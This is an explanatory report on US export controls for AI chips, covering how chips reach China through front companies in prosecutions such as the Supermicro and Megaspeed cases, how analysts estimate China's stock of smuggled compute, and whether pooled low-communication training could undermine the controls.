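# Sanctioned states assembling training compute from smuggled chips and rented foreign cloud

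## What the export controls restrict, and the argument that pooled training would defeat them

US export controls on AI chips forbid the sale of the most powerful processors to buyers in China, Russia and other restricted states, or require a government license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The first set, from October 2022, had a military purpose. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), AI models trained on such chips can improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Since 2022, restricted buyers have obtained controlled chips through front companies that hide the end user, and have rented them in data centers abroad. Newer training methods might let a buyer combine these scattered chips to train a leading model despite the controls.

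### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for games. AI models mainly multiply big tables of numbers, and GPUs are much better suited to this than ordinary processors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The US company Nvidia dominates the market, and other chips are usually compared with its H100, released in 2022. A cluster is a group of chips at one site, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

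That job is often a training run. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text, have the chips calculate how to change each parameter so the model predicts that text slightly better, make the changes and repeat. The run is this whole process, from a fresh model to a finished one, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them could perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. Real runs get only part of that, because chips sit idle while data travels between them.

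This idle time is the main reason developers have kept big runs in one place. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, so even one copy must be split across several chips that pass intermediate results back and forth. Developers then run many copies side by side. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this method, called data parallelism, in which each copy works through its own share of the data, updates its parameters and synchronizes with the other copies. Traditionally the copies synchronize at every step, and a run has many thousands of steps. Nvidia lists a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in the same server, which is fast enough to send 200 gigabytes in under a second. An internet line of one gigabit per second would take about 27 minutes.

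Some companies have spread training runs over several sites, in large part because the runs need so much electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, which is roughly the demand of 80,000 households, and cite Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained in more than one data center. Running a single job across separate sites is called pooling. Google and OpenAI can do it with very fast private links between sites. Low-communication training is meant for sites without such links. Copies of the model exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, so ordinary long-distance connections are enough.

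Analysts add up different chip models in H100-equivalents. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, bases the unit on dense 8-bit operations per second, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The unit doesn't account for location, so ten thousand H100s in one hall count the same as ten thousand spread over fifty warehouses, though only the chips in the hall are ready for a large training run.

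US rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 in the formula is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Datasheets count the same way, so in practice the calculation is the datasheet speed, in trillions, times the bit length. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure depends on a shortcut for tables in which half the entries are zero. BIS counts only dense operations, without the shortcut, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is roughly 15,800.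 The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip handles half as many of them per second.

The strictest class of controlled chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also belongs to that class if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. Without this second test, a seller could offer smaller chips of the same quality and the buyer could order more of them.

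### The controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The October 2022 rule restricted chips going to China only if they exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's response. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. Instead, Nvidia blew tiny fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their links to other chips without reducing their processing power. It sold the result as the A800, then released the H800, a similar version of the A100's successor, the H100. Nvidia sold both legally to China for about a year, and they were so close to the originals that there was effectively no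 demand for large-scale smuggling during that time.

This episode bears on the argument about pooling because the 2022 rule relied partly on slow links to make chips work poorly together. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's engineering improvements are ideal for chips with limited link speed. Software has therefore already made up for a restriction on communication, though inside a cluster and not between distant sites.

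In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance per square millimeter, as the National Law Review explained at the time. Sales of the A800 and H800 to China ended. The rule also covered many more countries. BIS would now presume denial for any license application from an arms-embargoed destination or from a company headquartered in one, wherever the company was located.

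Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the new thresholds. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the chip in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July. Chinese regulators then blocked H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up tiered licensing for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

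The largest loosening concerned the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress rates it at almost six times the power of the H20. On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as the legal publisher JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on January 15. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are fairly heavy:

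- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The recipient must screen the people who use the chips over a network, and the applicant must list remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. H200s still need a license, so how far the gap narrows in practice depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many chips Beijing lets in.

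Russia faces broader restrictions than China. Both countries are on the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, and both face a presumption of denial for the most powerful chips. But China otherwise trades with the United States on a huge scale, and its companies can buy chips below the thresholds and can now apply for H200s with some prospect of success. The January 2026 rule does not ease the controls on Russia, which has been under broad sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies restrict many ordinary electronics as well as AI chips, and they have cut major Russian banks off from much of the international payment system. A Russian laboratory may therefore struggle to buy even hardware far weaker than an H100, or to pay a foreign cloud company.

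### Smuggling, buying, renting and pooling

Discussions of Chinese computing power often conflate sources of compute that differ in legal status and in the traces they leave. Smuggling, or diversion, means moving a chip to a buyer or country to which BIS has not licensed its sale. This breaks US law, although reselling the chip inside China is legal there. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

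Chinese companies have also bought a great many chips lawfully. They could buy A100s until October 2022, A800s and H800s until the 2023 rule, and H20s until April 2025. The restrictions also cover their subsidiaries abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that exports of advanced chips to China-headquartered firms have required a license since November 2023, even when the receiving office is in another country.

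Renting differs from buying because the chip stays with its owner and the customer gets only remote access. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers could generally rent chips this way as of April 2026, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. A November 2026 rule now requires a license for chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to these customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

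Pooling lets a buyer combine chips it already has or rents, in principle all of them, but it doesn't supply any new ones. One company's stock may be quite mixed, as DeepSeek's case shows. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. Of these four models, only the H100 was never legal to sell to China in the period. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on H800s. Nobody has proved the H100 claim in court, and even if it is true, most of the stock could have come from lawful sales.

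### The argument in five premises

The worry about pooling was at first about oversight in general. Several existing and proposed laws impose requirements on training runs above a FLOP threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run among cloud providers so that no single provider sees one large enough to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this to splitting up bank deposits to evade money-laundering rules, and adds that if distributed training keeps scaling, the physical detectability of leading runs "could erode within a decade". It also cites Mueller, a more radical skeptic, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing infrastructure.

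Kryś and colleagues do not extend the warning to export controls. Low-communication training changes how a developer can use computing power, they point out, but a run does not need less of it, so they expect controls on chips to stay relevant. This seems right for a buyer who is short of chips. It does not settle the case of a buyer who has enough chips in total and lacks only a single place to run them. For that buyer, the argument that pooling would defeat the controls needs all five of the premises below. Someone who gave each of them a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the whole argument at about 17%. (They are probably not independent, and the 70% is only for illustration.)

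1. **Restricted buyers hold much controlled computing power.** The evidence would have to be a count of working chips that arrived, since an indictment may cover chips that were stopped on the way. It should also show who controls them. A national total divided among a hundred competing companies is not a stock that any one of them can use, unless a government or a large firm can bring the owners together. Russia needs a count of its own.

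2. **That computing power sits in scattered clusters, each too small for a leading run.** Supporting this takes information about sites: how many chips each one has, how fast the links inside it are, and how many chips a leading run now requires. The premise can fail in a way that is no comfort to BIS. If the chips already sit in big clusters, the buyer can train on them directly and has no need of pooling.

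3. **Low-communication training can join the clusters at a tolerable distance penalty.** The distance penalty is the extra computing power, time or loss of model quality that comes from training across sites. The best evidence would be a large model trained over ordinary long-distance links, with a comparable model trained in one cluster to measure it against. Small demonstrations of DiLoCo, the best-known method, help only if there is good reason to think the penalty stays modest as models grow. A restricted buyer may also have a mixture of chip types and unreliable sites, which a test on identical hardware would not capture.

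4. **Pooling gives the buyer more than its other options.** Here one needs a comparison at equal cost. The same money might rent one large cluster abroad, or buy licensed H200s or domestic chips. The scattered clusters have other uses too, such as running finished models for customers or doing smaller experiments, and a pooled run would take them away from that work for months.

5. **The controls would neither prevent nor notice the pooled run.** Prevention is partly a legal question, about which sales, rentals and connections between data centers need a license, and partly one of how often BIS catches violations. Noticing depends on what cloud companies, chip makers and governments can observe, and on whether they share it, since a provider that sees only its own part of a run may have no reason for suspicion. The evidence also has to isolate what pooling adds. If BIS has already lost track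 of a smuggled chip, it would probably miss a training run on that chip whether or not the run was pooled.

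## How restricted chips reach China through front companies

Most of what investigators know about chip smuggling comes from cases in which a front company bought the chips. Epoch AI found middlemen in every known diversion case, and its median guess is that about four-fifths of all smuggled chips pass through brokers or resellers. These cases are the best evidence that restricted buyers hold a lot of controlled computing power. But they are easy to misread, because prosecutors may count the chips ordered, the chips shipped, or the chips that reached China, and news reports tend to give the largest figure available.

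### From a lawful sale to a buyer in China

Diversion, the unlicensed transfer of a chip to a restricted buyer or country, can happen long after the first sale, because US rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A company in Malaysia that ships an American server on to China is making a "reexport" under those rules and needs a US license, just as an exporter in California would.

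Most cases begin with what looks like an ordinary purchase. A server maker sells machines containing Nvidia chips, typically eight in each, to a company in a third country. Such sales often needed no license at the time. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said this was true of sales to Malaysia and Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The buyer claims that it will use the servers itself, but it is a front company that sends them on to China, usually through brokers who already have customers there.

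Resale inside China is legal, so dealers there can sell export-controlled chips fairly openly. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 dealers on online marketplaces. Epoch AI puts resale prices at perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The customers vary. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Those chips count toward China's total, but they are of little use to an AI laboratory unless it can buy or borrow them.

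If the front company lied to the seller about who would use the servers, the first sale only appeared lawful. Prosecutors therefore tend to charge everything from the first order to the last shipment as one conspiracy. In the largest case so far, they allege that people inside the server maker arranged the false orders themselves.

### The Supermicro case

That case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to order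 servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro allegedly delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 had them shipped on to China. Prosecutors also say the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team with false records and non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, when the real ones had allegedly already gone to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, but the value of those smuggled to China is less certain. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. The Justice Department's release gives a value only for shipments to China from late April to mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. A less specific passage of the indictment,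 quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that Company-1 could neither store nor use so many servers, and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore models the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

The number of chips depends heavily on which dollar figure is used. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought around 80,000 chips, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Half of them were B200s, which are much faster than H100s. At the same average price and mix, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. The two totals differ by about 112,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Epoch AI attributes to the next largest case in its table.

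Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, AsiaOne reports. (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, although an agreement normally comes before the plea.) Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and Supermicro has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but much weaker evidence for the $2.5 billion and $510 million figures, which no trial has yet tested.

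### Smaller prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Attempted exports seem to make up most of that sum. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China. Other cases in its table imply a price of about $25,000 a chip, which would make these worth about $44 million, a little over a quarter of the total. A law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), leaves out the attempted exports and says Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million.

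The same investigation led to the arrest of two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Hsu's plea does not establish that either man is guilty.

A larger case followed on October 1, 2026, when federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called EarthMade Computer. The title of the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) presents the smuggling as fact, but Lui had only been charged. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, lists the three counts as conspiracy to violate export-control laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui bought restricted servers through EarthMade and sent them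 to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They also allege that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, which accounts for more than half of the $300 million.

The Lui case is unusual because an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. In most of the other cases, the public account traces the chips only to a broker or to "China", so it is impossible to tell whether they went to a leading laboratory, a university or an appliance company.

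Two older cases show that a large reported figure may not reflect the number or power of chips in use. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order, placed in the name of a Thai company, for 750 servers at about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a controlled chip. The order does not establish that any servers arrived. The Tampa case is smaller, but the evidence of exports is firmer. Courthouse News reports that the accused exported 400 Nvidia chips through Thailand and Malaysia, that law enforcement stopped two more shipments, and that entities in China wired more than $3.89 million in return. The front company was nominally in real estate, though prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal. The 400 chips were A100s, an older model, and Epoch AI counts them as 126 H100-equivalents.

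EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across five US prosecutions, and the outcomes so far include guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people on August 24, 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would be about 590 chips at eight per server.

### Megaspeed

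No prosecutor has charged Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but the number of chips in question could rival the Supermicro case. Between its start in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI takes most of them to be B200s and puts them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. (Megaspeed is apparently not the Company-1 of the Supermicro indictment, since reports name different suppliers.)

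A gap between two counts is weaker evidence than a shipment record, because Megaspeed may have had hardware in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that BIS inspectors visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found servers that were supposedly in operation still sealed in their shipping crates. The article suggests that Megaspeed might have meant to send them elsewhere, presumably to China. The servers could also have been in crates because Megaspeed had bought hardware faster than it could install it. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

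The other open question is who owns the company. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, traced the company's ownership in a September 2026 report and described a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China (C4ADS, 2026). A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or profits from a company, regardless of whose name is on the shares.

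Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and was renamed in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which draws on business filings. *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025), which contains a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed's sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The two share a director, Tan Yong Peng, and a company secretary, both Singaporean citizens. Thairath Online, a Thai outlet that summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, says Megaspeed was sold to Tan's company in November 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later. For *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026),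 Liang visited the address that Swiftdata had registered in April.

An odd address is weak evidence, because many holding companies have no real office. Megaspeed's finances are stronger evidence. It held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its assets then grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year, while the filings, as AsiaOne reports them, show less than $1 million in cash going to investing activities. If those figures are right, someone else must have financed nearly all of the hardware, perhaps suppliers on credit, a leasing company or customers who paid in advance. The financier's identity would be a better guide to whom the chips serve than the share register is.

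Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to a Bloomberg report relayed on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In the same article, an Nvidia spokesperson says that Nvidia found no diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. This does not quite contradict C4ADS, since a company can have only Singaporean shareholders and still have a beneficial owner in China. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A full and credible census would answer most of the question about the 50,000.

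The official inquiries into Megaspeed are still open. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In 2025 Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) commented on the live investigation, which is unusual, in a joint statement with Commerce to correct what the two departments called inaccurate information. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports.

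Singapore's police are separately investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending a chip to China in breach of American rules is not in itself an offence there. The police can act if, for example, someone lied to a supplier, since that may be fraud.

### Restricted chips on the Chinese side

Researchers can also trace the chips back from their buyers. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came as parts of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026)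 also reports purchases by universities. In 2024, C4ADS and the *New York Times* had already identified 12 state-affiliated entities that had bought restricted chips since the first controls.

One advantage of these records over an indictment is that a university has little reason to invent a purchase. They are weaker evidence of how the chips got there, because a procurement record may not show when a chip entered China, and an A100 that arrived before October 2022 would have come in legally. The numbers are also tiny, since 56 chips would fill only seven servers. C4ADS argues that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it covered only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents name. That is surely right, but even a hundred times as many would be only 5,600 chips. The purchases matter more for the military purpose of the controls than for any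 attempt to assemble the compute for a leading training run.

C4ADS's trade data have a similar limit. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server in the Lui case. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved 38 times the C4ADS total in a few weeks. Either trade data miss nearly everything the big schemes move, or prosecutors have greatly overstated the schemes' size. Sun's plea makes the first explanation more likely.

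In October 2026, B300 chips were also reported in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. The B300 is well above the performance ceiling that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, so a lawful sale to China is very unlikely. If the reports are accurate, they are evidence that newest-generation chips reached China and went into service, but they don't identify the exporter.

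### Chips that never enter China

Suppose that Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips turn up in a Malaysian warehouse, and that the company's hidden owner proves to be Chinese. The chips would be in the country listed on the paperwork, but they would still count as diverted if diversion is judged by the buyer rather than the country. A Chinese company that buys through a Singaporean front still needs the license that BIS requires for its offices abroad, and the front hides the Chinese ownership that triggers this requirement. By that standard, the diversion would be complete at the sale, before the chips had moved anywhere else.

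Legality depends on whether the owner really is Singaporean and the Chinese company is only a customer. Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to MEXC, and such rentals were generally lawful at the time. The chips, the building and the user could all be the same if the owner were Chinese.

Some arrangements can fall between renting chips and owning them through a front company. A Chinese customer might pay for the hardware in advance and reserve all of it for years, while Singaporeans hold the shares in the company that nominally owns it. On paper this is a rental, but the customer has most of what an owner would have. Treating every such contract as diversion would include much ordinary cloud business, since large customers often reserve capacity long in advance. Checking only who holds the shares would let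 any front company pass. A more workable test is probably whether the Chinese customer can tell the nominal owner to sell or move the chips. Investigators would need contracts and messages to establish that, and counting chips at the site would not help.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling covers only chips physically moved into China. It would exclude a cluster in Malaysia with a hidden Chinese owner, even though a restricted buyer controlled every chip.

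A CBS News investigation from November 2026, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the US had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Buying the chips inside the United States requires no export license because it is not an export. Shipping them to Southeast Asia is an export, and whether it needs a license depends on the country and the buyer.

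On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An American company with a Chinese parent might try to use that exception, but it will not help if BIS looks to the parent's location, as it already does for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The transfers CBS describes would be diversion only if at least one of them needed a license that nobody had obtained.

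## How much smuggled computing power China holds

The known cases can't be added up to give a national total, because some of the chips in them never reached China and an unknown amount of smuggling has escaped notice. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed attempt to correct for both problems. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. The 90% interval runs from 290,000, which would be about a fifth of China's total, to 1.6 million, which would be more than half.

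Epoch AI estimated China's smuggled computing power in two ways. One estimate starts with chips diverted from the lawful supply chain, and the other starts with chips that dealers were selling inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should be about the same. Epoch AI therefore averaged them instead of adding them.

### From alleged cases to a total

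Epoch AI's list of diversion cases has twelve entries from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six A100s to the Supermicro servers. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

total = alleged amount × share that reached China × accuracy of reporting ÷ detection rate

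The detection rate is the share of all diverted computing power that investigators or journalists have found. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro (half to all of the servers) and Megaspeed (none to all of the missing chips) brings the 282,000 down to about 191,000. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reporting is 80%, which leaves 153,000. The rest depends on the detection rate:

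| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Raising the figure from 25% to 80% cuts the total by more than two-thirds, even though the evidence is the same. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws each input at random from its range instead of using midpoints, gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

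Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25% relies on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

The rate could reasonably be higher than 25%. When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they can often reconstruct earlier shipments too, and a scheme worth billions is hard to hide. But few people are looking. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chip companies also have little reason to look hard, since an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation. Prosecutions are slow as well. The indictment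 came long after BIS's hold on shipments to Supermicro's Company-1, so other cases from 2025 may still be secret.

In the simple calculation, a 25% rate implies about 460,000 diverted H100-equivalents that nobody had found by April 2026, more than four times the midpoint for the Supermicro case. If the rate is about right, more very large cases should surface.

### From dealers to a total

The resale estimate follows the method of Grunewald and Fist, who multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, the range is 38 to 150 dealers. The *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 stores. The number of chips each dealer sells is much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, or roughly 118,000 chips sold through dealers.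 If 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, as Epoch AI assumes, the total smuggled that year was about 144,000.

The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips each dealer sells. Grunewald and Fist collected news reports that suggest an average of about 200 chips per dealer a year, which would put the 2024 total near 18,000. They chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That seems sensible, since a few large dealers can outsell all the others, but it makes the estimate depend on how many large dealers there are, and reporters have documented only a handful.

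A search of three Chinese online marketplaces offers a rough check on estimates of China's smuggled computing power. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, and the stock some sellers stated implies around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some listings may be fake, and buyers of thousands of chips probably negotiate in private.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 because there was less reporting on it. It also allowed for larger sellers from April to July, when the H20 restriction pushed buyers toward smuggled chips. The *Financial Times* had reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips in those months, with one seller, Gate of the Era, handling almost $400 million. Over both years, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

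The combined median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 even though Epoch AI gave the diversion side more weight in the average, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each side is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million, so that each has a median of 500,000. If you draw one value from each side and average the two, the nine equally likely results have a median of 1.1 million, because one high draw pulls the average up. The real effect is much smaller. Someone who trusts the case evidence more than the dealer model could therefore reasonably use 530,000.

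Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. They are probably not fully independent, since both sides rely on what a fairly small number of reporters and prosecutors chose to pursue. The interval may therefore need to be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other groups have published totals. Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, added an estimate for 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents in all, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

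| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close, and much of the remaining gap comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, while the CNAS model assumes about 67% were H100s or H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. It also counted the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents, even though the CNAS model includes many weaker A100s. Converting those chips gives 103,000 H100-equivalents, which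 would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its dealer model from the same source. All three are also sensitive to single news stories. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's simulated estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

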